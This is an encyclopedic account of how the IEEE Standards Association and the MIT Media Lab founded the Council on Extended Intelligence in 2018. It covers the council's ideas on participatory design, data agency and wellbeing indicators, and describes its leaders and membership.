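# The founding of the Council on Extended Intelligence by the IEEE Standards Association and the MIT Media Lab in 2018

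## How did a standards body and a university laboratory come to found the Council?

The Council on Extended Intelligence (CXI) was an international group of academics, technologists and policymakers that set out to change how people talk about intelligent machines, how engineers design them and how governments measure the good they do. The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) and the MIT Media Lab launched it on 22 June 2018 with about 50 members. "Extended intelligence" was the founders' alternative to "artificial intelligence" and is roughly the view that intelligence belongs to whole systems of people, institutions and machines rather than to any single brain or program alone. IEEE and the MIT Media Lab announced the launch in a joint press release that listed IEEE, the Standards Association's parent body, as a third partner, but the Media Lab credited only the Standards Association and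 itself on its project page.

### The two founding bodies

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, calls itself the world's largest technical professional body. Its Standards Association (IEEE SA) brings companies and other interested parties together to agree on technical standards, which are written specifications that let products from different makers work together or record good practice. According to the press release, IEEE SA had more than 1,250 standards in force at the time and more than 650 in development.

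Ethics had already become part of that work. IEEE SA ran a programme called the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (A/IS, IEEE SA's term for what most people call AI). In July 2018 an InformationWeek article, whose author disclosed having just joined the programme, put its membership at 1,050. IEEE SA had by then approved 14 standards projects that grew out of the programme, though a project is only the start of a standard. The programme's guidance document, *Ethically Aligned Design*, ran to more than 260 pages. The Council was therefore neither IEEE SA's first venture into the ethics of AI nor its largest. It was not going to write standards itself, although it might propose some.

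The MIT Media Lab is a research laboratory and graduate school at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It dates from 1985, and companies help fund it through memberships. Designers and biologists work there alongside engineers, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was on the founding faculty. Joi Ito, who directed the Lab from 2011 until he resigned in 2019, had run Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a family of free copyright licences. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Practice of Change* (2018), Ito describes himself as a college drop-out and a connector of ideas and people, and he acted as a connector in the Council's founding.

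### Ito and the idea of extended intelligence

The phrase "extended intelligence" came from the Media Lab, where Ito and Kevin Slavin, who founded the Lab's Playful Systems group, wrote an essay with that title on 10 February 2016. Ito later worked it into his dissertation. The essay starts with an old division in computing. In 1963 John McCarthy started a laboratory at Stanford to build a thinking machine, and Douglas Engelbart formed a group to build computers that would make small teams of people more capable. Ito and Slavin leaned towards Engelbart, but they wanted to ask first where intelligence is located. If it has always been spread across many minds and the tools that connect them, then a learning machine is a new part of an existing network, and it seems wrong to treat humans and machines as competitors.

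Most money in AI went into making machines smarter, but Ito and Slavin preferred that the Lab work on the connections, for example by having professionals help train a model that they would later use. Another Lab project, "society-in-the-loop", drew ethical norms from communities, trained machines on them and then tested the machines with the public. Ito and Slavin cited chess as evidence for their approach, saying that teams of people and computers beat both the strongest human players and the best programs, though this was true at most of the programs of the day. They also admitted that a networked intelligence might go horribly wrong and become a hive mind. In response they proposed more research on the connections, which offered little reassurance.

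By October 2016, Ito had discussed extended intelligence with President Barack Obama in a conversation about AI, according to MIT News. MIT News described extended intelligence as a use of machine learning for augmentation, which is much narrower than what Ito and Slavin had proposed.

Andre Uhl, a researcher at the Lab who later led the Council's project on extended intelligence, gave a different account of its origin in 2019. He recalled that he, Ito and others at the Lab first connected through a shared interest in awareness, and that this interest later turned into the idea of extended intelligence, a non-reductionist way of understanding AI. The Council uses "reductionism" to mean treating people and societies as simple quantities to compute or optimise.

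Some evidence from the time supports this. In a blog post of 4 January 2017, *Conversation with Andre and Karthik*, Ito wrote that two people who had taken the awareness class he taught with Tenzin Priyadarshi, a Buddhist monk, had independently begun to connect AI with non-duality. Non-duality is the idea, common in Buddhist thought, that the division between self and world is not fundamental. But the 2016 essay was written eleven months before the post, and it draws on Engelbart and Minsky, not Buddhism. Uhl's account is probably a better explanation of the term's later meaning than of its origin.

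### The manifesto against the singularity

The later meaning is clear in *Resisting Reduction* (2017), Ito's manifesto against the technological singularity, the predicted point at which exponentially improving AI overtakes human beings and transforms their condition. Ito had long planned such a text, and an invitation from the literary agent John Brockman to reread the mathematician Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* helped shape it. Uhl was on the editing team. A draft was public by 31 October 2017, when the blog Boing Boing summarised it under the headline *Resisting Reduction Manifesto*. Ito also posted version 1.0 on his own site as *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*.

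Ito starts with living things, which exchange many "currencies", such as oxygen and glucose, each useful only to certain processes. There is no master currency, and feedback between the processes keeps the whole system in balance. Human civilisation, by contrast, runs mainly on money and power, and he compares companies that pursue exponential growth to cancer cells, which multiply regardless of the organ they are in.

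Ito describes belief in the singularity as the same worship of growth applied to computing. He rejects its adherents' assumptions that computers can know and simulate the world and that a system with enough computing power will somehow learn to regulate itself. More computation, he writes, makes us more computationally powerful but not more intelligent. Corporations already outlive their members and amount to more than the sum of their parts, so one could call them a kind of superintelligence. He finds it naive to expect more of the same to solve the world's problems.

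Ito then writes that growth in nature usually follows an S-curve, which speeds up, slows and levels off. His dissertation gives the standard formula, $S(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. When $x$ is a large negative number, this is almost the same as the plain exponential $e^x$. At $x = -5$ both are about 0.0067, and they differ by less than one per cent. At $x = 5$ the S-curve has flattened out at 0.99, while the exponential has reached 148. Someone who sees only the early part of the curve therefore cannot tell which one it is.

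This is a sound argument against predicting the singularity only by extrapolating past progress. It does not rule out a singularity, though, because an S-curve can level off far above human ability as easily as below it, and Ito gives no reason to expect either.

He gives historical examples of the harm that simple theories do when people apply them to society. Schools built their teaching around B. F. Skinner's principle of reinforcement, and many still rely on drill, although learning scientists now think it works only for a narrow range of learning. Eugenics grossly oversimplified the role of genes and helped fuel the Nazi genocide.

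The last part of the argument concerns the designer's relation to the system. Wiener's early cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback, assumed an observer outside the system who could understand and control it. Ito thinks that people who try to fix problems such as climate change and chronic disease are part of those problems, and that earlier fixes are often among the causes. So he asks designers to replace control with humility, and to design systems as participants in them ("participant design", which the Council also called participatory design). Success would then mean flourishing, or vigour and health, rather than scale. He borrows from the systems researcher Donella Meadows the claim that changing a system's goals and paradigms does far more than changing its rules, and he concludes that culture, including music, is the best place to intervene.

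A project to build a "new narrative" about AI follows naturally from that conclusion. In the manifesto, Ito also said he was heartened that IEEE, the Media Lab's future partner, was starting design guidelines for AI around human wellbeing instead of economic impact.

### Karachalios and the OECD submission

Konstantinos Karachalios, the managing director of IEEE SA, had reached similar views and put them before governments. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member countries on economic policy, held a conference on AI in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017. A footnote in the Council's founding statement, *A Vision for Responsible Participant Design*, traces its three priority areas (a new narrative for intelligent technologies, people's control of their digital identity, and better measures of success) to a submission Karachalios made to that conference. The OECD's summary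 of the conference records broad agreement that AI needed policy frameworks, including policies to speed its adoption for innovation and growth. If the Council's third area is close to what he submitted, Karachalios was questioning growth as a measure of success at a meeting that largely took it for granted.

Karachalios made his case against reductionism in an interview with Byron Reese on the podcast Voices in AI. The interview took place after the launch, so it is evidence of what he thinks but not of what he told the OECD. He first objects to the premise that the brain is just a very good computer. He says that nobody can prove it and that people who hold it mistake a religion for science. He concedes that his own position is not scientific either.

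Karachalios argued that people are set apart by their ability to pose dilemmas, by which he meant problems that have only bad outcomes for the person who raises them. Someone who speaks up against an injustice, for example, may be killed for it, while the community gains. He did not think skill at solving problems sets people apart, because a chicken choosing which seed to peck next is optimising its movements, and some animals do this kind of optimising better than humans. Reese offered a counterexample from an experiment he had read about, in which rats looked at a hard puzzle and chose a small, certain reward instead of trying it. Karachalios replied that the rat has nothing to lose, so it faces no dilemma.

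The reply is fair given his definition, but it leaves open whether a machine could ever meet that definition. When asked whether a sufficiently complicated machine might, he answered "No, never". His reason, which is closer to a conviction than an argument, was that self-sacrifice cannot be explained by the conditions that come before it.

Karachalios also makes a political case. He fears that describing people as mere data processors will lead institutions to treat them that way. He calls anyone who has no agency over their own identity a slave, and thinks online tracking has brought most people close to that condition. As a remedy, he proposes software agents that would accompany people online and give a shoe shop, for example, only the information it needs to sell a pair of shoes.

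Karachalios told listeners to read Ito's manifesto for the ideas he had no time to explain. But he and Ito did not fully agree. Ito and Slavin had described machines as part of an intelligent network, while Karachalios believed that tools extend human intelligence and can never have any of their own.

### Havens and the Aspen roundtable

John C. Havens, executive director of the IEEE Global Initiative, connected the two institutions and took the same post at the Council. In *Embracing a Future with Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, an article published on the day of the launch, Ito says that he and Havens first met at an Aspen Institute roundtable on AI. Ito had thought of IEEE as a place where engineers worked out technical standards, and was surprised that Havens argued for ethics with such nuance. He writes that they had "soon" drafted the beginning of the Council and its mandate.

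Ito gives no date, but the Aspen Institute's reports suggest that August 2017 is more likely than August 2016. The participant list for the first roundtable, held on 1 and 2 August 2016, includes Ito but not Havens (Bollier, *Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age*). Havens spoke at the second, held from 6 to 8 August 2017 (Bollier, 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, The Great Disruptor*).

Havens's remarks there were already close to the Council's later programme. An Intel executive, Naveen Rao, had described the growth of AI as "symbiotic" with humans. Havens objected that there is no symbiosis when people cannot go to the holder of their data and ask for a copy. The Council would later use the term "data agency" for a person's ability to see, control and set terms for the use of data about them.

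In the longer text of his launch article, Ito explains why a laboratory with its own theory of intelligence would want a standards body as a partner. He writes that engineers take the ethics of machine learning seriously, but many don't feel that it is their job. He argues that if the organisation that represents engineers took part, values would become part of the engineering conversation. He thought that this made the Council different from other groups working on the future of AI. Karachalios gave a simpler reason on the podcast, saying that he was not alone in these concerns and that it was important to make alliances and act.

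### The meeting of 20 December 2017

The Council describes its own beginning in its first publication, *The Case for Extended Intelligence* (February 2019). On 20 December 2017 "a group of thinkers" met to consider how technological development might best support human and environmental flourishing. They had three questions before them:

- How does human intelligence manifest itself when computers are rapidly gaining power and speed?
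- What principles should guide the collection, processing and sharing of personal data?
- By what measure should we evaluate human progress?

The Council says that its mission statement and the basis of its vision took shape "in the span of a few hours". It does not say in this account who was present or where they met.

The group most likely needed only a few hours because it was joining together ideas that its leading members had already written down. The questions correspond one to one with the priority areas that the Council credits to Karachalios's submission of eight weeks earlier. Ito's manifesto had been public since October, and Boing Boing reported its version 1.0 on the day of the meeting. If Ito's "soon" means the autumn of 2017, he and Havens may also have had a draft mandate by then. Three project teams followed, one for each question, and the launch came six months later.

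The timeline below separates steps documented at the time or by an independent source from those supported only by the founders' later accounts.

| Date | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2016 | Ito and Slavin write "Extended Intelligence" | Essay, with the date from Ito |
| By January 2017 | Members of Ito's awareness class connect AI with non-duality | Ito's post from the time; the step from there to extended intelligence is Uhl's recollection only |
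| Probably August 2017 | Ito meets Havens in Aspen; they "soon" draft a mandate | Bollier for Havens's attendance; the meeting and the draft are Ito's recollection only |
| 26–27 October 2017 | Karachalios makes his submission to the OECD conference | OECD for the conference; the submission and its influence are the Council's word only |
| October–December 2017 | Ito publishes *Resisting Reduction* | Boing Boing and the Media Lab's publication record |
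| 20 December 2017 | A group meets and settles the Council's vision | The Council's recollection only, published 14 months later |
| 22 June 2018 | IEEE SA and the Media Lab launch the Council | Press release from IEEE and the MIT Media Lab |

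## What did the Council say it was for?

On its website, the Council on Extended Intelligence said its mission was to "proliferate the ideals" of responsible participant design, data agency and measures of prosperity that rank people and the planet above profit and productivity. The founders had not fully settled the wording, since they ask for "data symmetry" at one point in their vision statement and for data agency elsewhere. Symmetry is the larger demand, because someone who can see and control what a company holds on them has agency even if the company knows far more about them than they know about it.

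### The vision statement

The Council described its members as people who agreed with its vision statement. In the statement's opening, on technological progress, the founders accept that technology will shape the future, but they see no guarantee that what comes next will be beneficial, and they do not want people to define growth by speed or size alone. Don Wright, then president of IEEE SA, was blunter in the launch release from IEEE and the MIT Media Lab. He said that many technologists assume that progress is always good and its outcomes value-neutral, and that this assumption often makes technology part of the problem. Wright gave no evidence for his claim about what technologists believe, though it needs more support than the founders' modest claim.

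The founders then ask developers to deal with predictable risks at the design stage. Paul Nemitz, a Council member and an adviser at the European Commission, gave a good argument for this in the Council's 2019 report. He pointed out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds organisations that collect, process or pass on personal data, but leaves a company that only sells hardware or software "completely off the hook". If that company's product has no way to check deletions, nobody can tell whether a customer's data was deleted on request.

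This only helps with risks that someone can predict, though. The founders also hold, as Ito did in his manifesto, that past failures came from trying to control "complex-adaptive systems", such as economies, whose parts keep adjusting to one another. Many harms in such a system will surprise its designers. The founders' answer is participatory design, which is reasonable because the people who will live with a technology may foresee harms that its designers miss. But some harms will surprise everyone, and the founders offer no plan for those.

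They also want to get past the "us versus them" mentality they see in media stories about machines, because they think intelligent technologies are far more integrated with human life than the term "artificial intelligence" implies. *Reversing Reductionism with The Council on Extended Intelligence* (2018), the IEEE Standards Association's announcement of a July 2018 webinar, makes a stronger claim, that stories pitting people against machines devalue human emotion, spirituality and wisdom, and reduce people's wellbeing. Researchers could test that claim, but neither text cites any evidence for it. The complaint has some merit, since a driver who loses a job to a self-driving lorry has a quarrel with the firm that bought the lorry and not with the lorry, but a friendlier story about machines would not settle that quarrel.

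The weakest step in the founders' argument is their conclusion that nobody can create sound governance for these technologies with reductionist methods. Their only footnote cites an OECD submission by Karachalios, who is one of the founders. Governments also regulate many complicated things, such as traffic and air pollution, partly through simple numerical limits. The Council itself conceded in its 2019 report that adding up figures across people, time and places is necessary because people need summaries. The narrower claim that simple measures mislead those who rely on them alone still holds.

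### What "extended intelligence" meant

On the website, the founders present extended intelligence as the hypothesis that no "collection of neurons or code" produces intelligent thought or action by itself. If that is right, the intelligence behind a hospital's diagnosis belongs to the doctors, records, scanners and procedures together.

For the 2019 report, Havens, Uhl and Beeban Kidron, a member of the UK House of Lords, defined extended intelligence differently, as the "awareness resulting from values-driven participant design" among people, institutions and technology, with human and environmental flourishing as the priority. They seem to use "awareness" to mean what designers learn from the people who will use a system.

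The 2019 definition describes a goal, whereas the hypothesis is a claim about what intelligence is and could be true of good and bad systems alike. An advertising company that tracks millions of people has its intelligence spread across engineers, users and servers, but it would not meet the 2019 definition, because nobody designed its systems with the people it tracks or for their flourishing.

Someone can accept the hypothesis and still see no reason to favour participatory design, because where intelligence resides does not determine what anyone should do with it. The Council needed a separate moral argument, but it mostly took its values for granted. Havens, Uhl and Kidron built the values into the definition of extended intelligence. But if a system counts as extended intelligence only when it puts flourishing first, no harm from a real system can count as evidence against extended intelligence.

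Barack and Jaegle (2022) give the hypothesis some independent support in *Extended Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully. An agent will generally not perform as well if its context changes, and that context may include other agents, language and tools. They infer that the disposition belongs to the agent and its context together, which they call an "agent-in-context". One could dispute this inference, since people call a match flammable, not the match and the air, even though it lights only where there is oxygen. Either way, their thesis concerns task performance and does not commit them to promoting flourishing.

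Havens told InformationWeek in July 2018 that augmented intelligence centres on the human being, whereas extended intelligence takes in the relationships among people, machines and the environment. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister and a new Council member, developed the contrast in a recorded conversation with Uhl (Uhl and Tang, 2019). As they discussed it, augmentation treats a computer like an eyeglass or a bicycle, a tool that makes one person more able. Tang said that in extended intelligence, machines are catalysts for change in people, in society and in their relationship to the planet, but admitted that this was harder to explain. Uhl called extended intelligence "a deeply spiritual concept" at its core and said that the 2019 report had kept to its more pragmatic side.

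### Whether machines have intelligence at all

In 2019, the Council's official position was to refer to machines' "capabilities" rather than their "intelligence", to avoid making software sound human. It still called the machines "autonomous and intelligent systems", but explained that "intelligent" in that phrase meant only "capable".

Some members wanted to go further. Amandeep Gill, who ran the secretariat of a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, thought extended intelligence was a step forward from AI, but he warned that careless use of the word "intelligence" risked "leaking agency to software". He also said that people who stopped at human-machine teaming would still be yoking their intelligence to machines. Alex Pentland of the Media Lab seemed less worried. He suggested thinking of an AI and a human organisation as one continuous network in which AIs are "capabilities" or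 "actors", though Gill's warning would apply to a word like "actor".

Hruy Tsegaye, the founder of iCog Labs, asked which kind of AI his colleagues were talking about. He agreed that people often do not count narrow AI, built for particular tasks, as intelligent. But he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which did not yet exist, to have emotional as well as rational intelligence, and he thought it might become conscious. The real question for him was whether people were ready to "cultivate and babysit" such an entity, and whose values it would learn. That question is hard to ask when machines can be described only in terms of their capabilities.

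Other members were confident about the limits of machines. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna, said that recognising patterns and details was the only true intelligence in AI. Edson Prestes, a roboticist in Brazil, said that machines do not understand the meaning of the steps they take. Eva Kaili, a member of the European Parliament, expected AI to lack emotional intelligence for the foreseeable future. They were judging the systems of 2019. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Spiekermann's description now looks much too narrow, although a proof does not settle whether a machine understands or feels anything.

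### A new narrative

The founders set three priority areas and announced a project for each. One was to create a new narrative, because they thought the existing one encouraged people to treat machines as rivals and to add them to society piecemeal. They wanted developers to draw on systems dynamics, the study of how feedback among parts drives the behaviour of a whole, so that new algorithms would make existing systems more robust without reinforcing their biases. The project for this area, "Extended Intelligence – Awareness and Action", was to introduce extended intelligence and participatory design through articles, webinars and a curriculum for organisations.

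Participatory design is the more practical of those two subjects. In its 2019 report, the Council gave the example of an issue guide on driverless cars. The Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes (CSPO) at Arizona State University made the guide with the Kettering Foundation, which studies the public's role in democracy. Mahmud Farooque, a Council member who worked at CSPO, said that critics had faulted CSPO's earlier public engagement because experts chose the questions and lay people only discussed them.

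The remedy was a method called "naming and framing". In CSPO's *Naming and Framing Citizen Concerns about Emerging Technology*, Nicholas Felts of the Kettering Foundation contrasts it with projects that blame public disputes about science on citizens' ignorance. Felts thinks knowledge matters, but that such disputes also depend on judgement about what a community should do. So the guide's makers would first ask citizens what worried them about self-driving cars, then build the choices around those worries. CSPO held focus groups in rural Cumberland and urban Baltimore, Maryland, according to its *What Priorities Should Citizens Consider as Driverless Vehicles Become a Reality?*

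The finished guide, National Issues Forums' *Driverless Vehicles* (2018), presents three options for what people should prioritise in developing and using these vehicles. Each option comes with actions and drawbacks.

| Option | A possible action | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in control | Require a licensed human behind the wheel at all times | Roads may get no safer, since human error causes about 90% of crashes |
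| Preserve jobs and create new ones | Retrain professional drivers for other careers | Wealthy cities may gain jobs while rural regions lose them |
| Support driverless vehicles for safety and traffic | Require every vehicle sold to be fully autonomous | People could no longer drive themselves, and hackers could attack vehicles on a large scale |

In a forum, participants first describe how the issue may affect them or their families. They then give each option equal time, ask whether its drawbacks are acceptable, and finish by looking for common ground and the trade-offs they found hardest. The stakes on each side are large, since about 3.5 million Americans drove trucks, taxis, buses or delivery vehicles for a living, and 37,461 people died on US roads in 2016.

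The guide gives jobs the same weight as safety, which engineers asked to build a better car might well not have done. It is hard to tell how much of this came from citizens, because CSPO says the focus groups gave "input" but does not describe what they said. The guide also settled one question in advance by stating that the push towards automation was "not likely to be reversed" and that the issue was how to deal with it. The participants were weighing public policy, not designing a vehicle, and no manufacturer had agreed to act on what they decided. The Council planned to use the same open framing for discussions in twelve cities about the future of the internet.

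### Control of digital identity

In the second area, the Council objected to businesses that track people's behaviour and rely on outdated forms of consent, and to states and companies seeking any data they can get. It argued that such surveillance had eroded trust and could lead to authoritarianism. By 2019 it was calling the data trail each person leaves a "digital twin", a partial copy of the person that others control.

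The project, "Digital Identity – Democracy by Design", was to write a data policy template for governments and organisations. The founders doubted that one solution could work everywhere, so they promised general good practice that each country could adapt, along with recommendations on tools such as identity management systems and blockchains. The Council gave more detail in evidence it sent to the UK's data protection regulator in 2018. A child, or a parent on the child's behalf, would write privacy terms that software can read, stating the child's preferences and stage of development.

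The Council was less clear about what kind of right people have over their data. Pentland wanted them to have ownership rights, so that they could "stand in the marketplace and negotiate". Kidron thought that talk of property adopted the companies' view, and that the struggle was really about autonomy. Greg Adamson, of the University of Melbourne, argued that nobody should ask for some kinds of data, even from people who would agree, because asking diminishes their dignity. The project team, which included Kidron, wrote that individuals should set the terms for how their data is used, but also that the law should make data "a default public resource". To write a policy template, the Council would have had to choose between these positions, or at least specify which kinds of data each applied to.

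The team also divided the world into three, saying that Europe empowers the individual, Asia the state and the United States the corporation. This division is rather crude for a body opposed to reductionism. A few months later, Tang told Uhl that Taiwan's privacy law was European in style.

### Measures of success

The founders argued that what people measure shapes the goals they set, and that indexes such as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period, reward short-term gains. They argued that intelligent technologies would speed up an economy already pursuing the wrong goals, increasing inequality and concentrating wealth and power. The project "Enlightened Indicators – Measuring What's Good Versus Simply Growth" was to create a wellbeing indicator template for governments and organisations, building on existing work such as the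 OECD's Better Life Index and the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals.

The Council supported this part of its programme with more evidence than any other. Its 2019 report sets out several gaps in GDP. GDP mainly counts market transactions, so it leaves out unpaid care, and it does not separate activity that improves people's lives from activity that harms them. It ignores environmental damage and the distribution of income. It also measures only current output, which can grow for decades while a country adds little to the wealth that output depends on. Between 1980 and 2015, Canada's GDP grew more than five times faster than its comprehensive wealth, which includes people's skills and natural resources as well as buildings and machines. Over the same period, its marketable natural assets, such as timber, minerals and farmland, fell by 17% per head.

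Tsegaye added Ethiopia, where he said GDP grew quickly through 28 years of tyranny and the people were unhappy. A 1995 study by the Center for Partnership Studies was weaker evidence. In it, the prevalence of contraception tracked quality of life more closely than GDP did on only five of ten measures. Riane Eisler, the Center's president and the study's lead author, was also a Council member.

The report urged caution about correlations. It reproduced sixteen data sets in which two quantities have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In one set the points follow a curve, in another they fall into two separate groups, and in a third a single outlier distorts the result. A government that saw only the correlation could not tell these sets apart.

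Their proposed remedies fit badly with the Council's views on surveillance. They suggested improving the measurement of wellbeing through research with mobile phone records, social media posts and wearable sensors that pick up facial expressions, heart rate and eye movements. They said researchers must use phone records in a "privacy-conscientious way", but a state that could infer its citizens' mental health from their phones would have much of the power the Council feared elsewhere.

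Members also differed on how strongly to criticize GDP. Kate Raworth, an economist at Oxford, wanted progress in this century to be defined as balance and health instead of growth alone. Tang, who had joined the project on indicators, was glad that by June 2019 the project had moved away from an "anti-GDP narrative", which would have been "a little bit militant and actually not very practical". Tang preferred to treat GDP as one of the 169 targets under the Sustainable Development Goals, useful for lifting people out of poverty and for little else. Uhl agreed that the Council should challenge a paradigm without making enemies of the people who believe in it. The 2019 report reflects this shift, with the Council referring to "complementing or extending" existing indicators.

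In an undated remark, Tang called GDP extraordinarily easy to inflate, since one can destroy something and pay people to rebuild it. Telling stories to one's children, Tang said, adds nothing to GDP because nobody buys or sells anything.

### No power to set standards

The Council could propose standards but not set them, so it could not oblige anyone to adopt its ideas. Karachalios told InformationWeek that the Council would direct the public to IEEE's P7000 working groups, where volunteers were drafting standards on the ethics of these technologies. The founders wanted more, writing that their new metrics "must be utilized in the setting of standards, ethical principles, and policy". But they promised to produce only teaching material and two templates, and governments and companies would decide whether to use them.

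## Who led the Council, and who joined it?

The Council could only persuade, so its influence depended largely on who its members were. Five of its six leaders worked for the two founding bodies. The wider membership grew from about 50 people at the launch to perhaps 100 a year later, but the only surviving list of names is a later one.

### The six leaders

In its 2019 report, the Council on Extended Intelligence listed its leaders as Joi Ito, Konstantinos Karachalios, John C. Havens, Andre Uhl, Katryna Dow and Tenzin Priyadarshi. The report gives a title only for Havens, the executive director.

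Ito and Karachalios ran the founding bodies and supplied most of the ideas. The Council's report quotes an essay they wrote together. *Humans and Systems Intelligence* argues that nobody can define intelligence exactly, and suggests thinking of human intelligence as part of an "ambient intelligence" that the natural environment also helps to produce. It leaves open whether machines are sophisticated enough to be part of this ambient intelligence, the point on which the two men disagreed elsewhere.

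Havens answered general and press inquiries, recruited members and co-wrote part of the report. He was also running the IEEE Global Initiative, so he probably didn't work for the Council full-time.

A 2018 biography for the Global Community Bio Summit lists Uhl as the Council's Project Lead. He was writing a doctorate at Harvard on systems design for the ethics and governance of AI, and he worked as a research associate in the office of Ito, the Media Lab's director. Uhl also talked to new members about what they might contribute. When Audrey Tang offered to publish a recording of one of these conversations, Uhl asked to check with Havens and the leadership team first.

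Priyadarshi, the Buddhist monk who had taught the awareness class with Ito, directed the Media Lab's Ethics Initiative. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he was also president of the Dalai Lama Center for Ethics and Transformative Values at MIT, where Uhl was a fellow. His work for the Council is the hardest to trace. He is not credited as an author of the 2019 report, and his only remark in it is that people have worked so hard at defining illness that they struggle even to picture optimum health.

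Dow was the only one of the six without a post at either founding body, though she chaired an IEEE working group on AI agents that handle personal data. She had founded Meeco, whose products included a distributed-ledger system (the kind of shared database behind blockchains) for controlling access and consent to personal data, according to the analyst firm KuppingerCole. Dow brought expertise to the digital identity project, which had promised recommendations on such tools, but her company also stood to gain from them. The Council's website listed Meeco beside her name, so readers could see the connection.

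### Who wrote for the three projects

Each project team produced one section of the 2019 report. The Council on Extended Intelligence credited authors for each section but did not say who led the teams.

| Project | Authors of its section |
|---|---|
| Extended Intelligence | Havens, Beeban Kidron, Uhl |
| Digital Identity | Dow, Kidron, Alpesh Shah (IEEE SA) |
| Enlightened Indicators | Sara Rendtorff-Smith and Vikash Mansinghka (both MIT) |

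Kidron has more credits than any of the six leaders, although she was not one of them. The Council also thanked her for editing. She chaired the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online. This probably explains why the Council's evidence to the UK data protection regulator was about children. The foundation's notice, *Council on Extended Intelligence publish The Case for Extended Intelligence*, lists Dow, Havens, Kidron and Uhl as contributors but not the two people who wrote the section on indicators.

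None of the six leaders wrote for that section, and its authors drew heavily on their own field, as volunteers naturally do. Mansinghka ran MIT's Probabilistic Computing Project, and Rendtorff-Smith led its applied research on data-driven governance. They recommended more research into probabilistic programming, a way of building statistical models that keep track of uncertainty, and cited three papers that Mansinghka had co-written. They also proposed a project based on the Social Wealth Economic Indicators, which came from the centre run by Riane Eisler, another member. The section doesn't compare these tools with rival methods, so a government couldn't judge from it whether they were the best choice, though they may well be good.

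Two other members, Mahmud Farooque and Katina Michael, both of Arizona State University, were to lead the discussions in twelve cities about the future of the internet.

### The founding members and the later list

IEEE and the MIT Media Lab announced on 22 June 2018 that about 50 individual members were joining, and referred readers to the Council's website for the names. The list that survives there has 86 names and was edited well after the launch. It gives no post for Ito, which suggests a date after he resigned from the Media Lab in 2019. It lists Don Wright, who was president of IEEE SA at the launch, as its president for "2016-2018".

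No copy of the list from June or July 2018 has been found. The MIT Media Lab posted the Council's statement on its site without the names, and The Living Library's *The Global Council on Extended Intelligence* also reproduces the statement without them. The founding list therefore cannot be fully reconstructed, and most of the 86 people may or may not have been on it.

A few people can be linked to the Council near its start. The launch release includes quotations from Ito, Wright and Havens, but only Havens has a Council title in it. The IEEE Standards Association advertised a webinar for 17 July 2018 with Uhl, Anja Kaspersen and Chelsea Barabas and described all three as members, so they had joined within 25 days of the launch and were probably among the first 50.

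The Council also said in 2019 that its launch list had included people from the European Parliament and the House of Lords. The later list has two from each: Eva Kaili and Julia Reda from the Parliament, and Kidron and the sociologist Anthony Giddens from the Lords. At least one of each pair was on the launch list, but it is unclear from the Council's remark which. A later KuppingerCole biography describes Dow as a "founding member", but it is weaker evidence than a document from the launch.

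The surviving list of 86 names may be incomplete as well as late. Uhl told Tang in June 2019 that the Council had about 100 members, though he may have been rounding up. The list also omits the futurist Jerome Glenn, whom an undated biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page describes as a Council member.

### Where the members came from

The table below sorts the 86 people by the first institution in their website entry. If an entry gives only a role, such as membership of an EU expert group, the table uses that role.

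| Sector | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | 17 | Joy Buolamwini, Rosalind Picard, Alex Pentland |
| Harvard | 8 | Lawrence Lessig, Jonathan Zittrain |
| IEEE | 9 | Karachalios, Havens, Wright |
| Other universities | 13 | Kate Raworth (Oxford), Lan Xue (Tsinghua) |
| Governments, parliaments and EU institutions | 11 | Kidron, Kaili, Tang |
| International bodies | 4 | Anne Carblanc (OECD), Amandeep Gill (UN) |
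| Companies | 12 | Vint Cerf (Google), Paul Daugherty (Accenture) |
| Civil society and other non-commercial bodies | 10 | Kade Crockford (American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts), Eisler |
| No institution given | 2 | Ito, Kaspersen |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Jeffrey Sachs counts as a university member because the centre he directed belonged to Columbia. Ali Shah of the BBC counts as non-commercial. Cyrus Hodes counts under governments as an adviser to a minister in the United Arab Emirates, though he had also co-founded an AI policy initiative. Moving these people would change a row's total by one or two but not the overall pattern.

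Of the 86 listed members, 38 came from universities, which fits the Council's statement that academics and technologists were its largest group. MIT and Harvard, both in Cambridge, Massachusetts, accounted for 25 of the 38. MIT, Harvard and IEEE together accounted for 34 members, or 40% of the list.

The real share is larger, because many people had a second tie. Six more entries mention one, including the entry for Raja Chatila, a Sorbonne professor who chaired the IEEE Global Initiative. Ito had directed the Media Lab, and Dow chaired her IEEE group. The MIT Media Lab also lists Crockford as a former Director's Fellow and Natalie Saltiel as a former programme manager. The Council's website lists Saltiel under an AI ethics fund. Counting these ties brings the total to 44, just over half.

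The members, however, had different views and professions. Buolamwini testified to Congress on facial recognition and civil rights in the Council's first year, and Crockford was worried about predictive policing. Other members included a Hollywood producer, a Catholic priest, a historian of racism (Ibram X. Kendi) and Steve Mann, who wanted people to be able to watch the institutions that watch them.

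### Who was missing

In its annual report, MIT (2019) called the members "a diverse array of global thought leaders". They were diverse in profession but much less so in geography. Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian at iCog Labs, is the only member listed with a post at an African organisation, and Edson Prestes of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil is the only one listed with a post in Latin America. Six worked in East Asia. No member is listed with a post at an Indian institution, although the Council discussed Aadhaar, India's national digital identity programme, as an example of how such schemes can affect people's rights.

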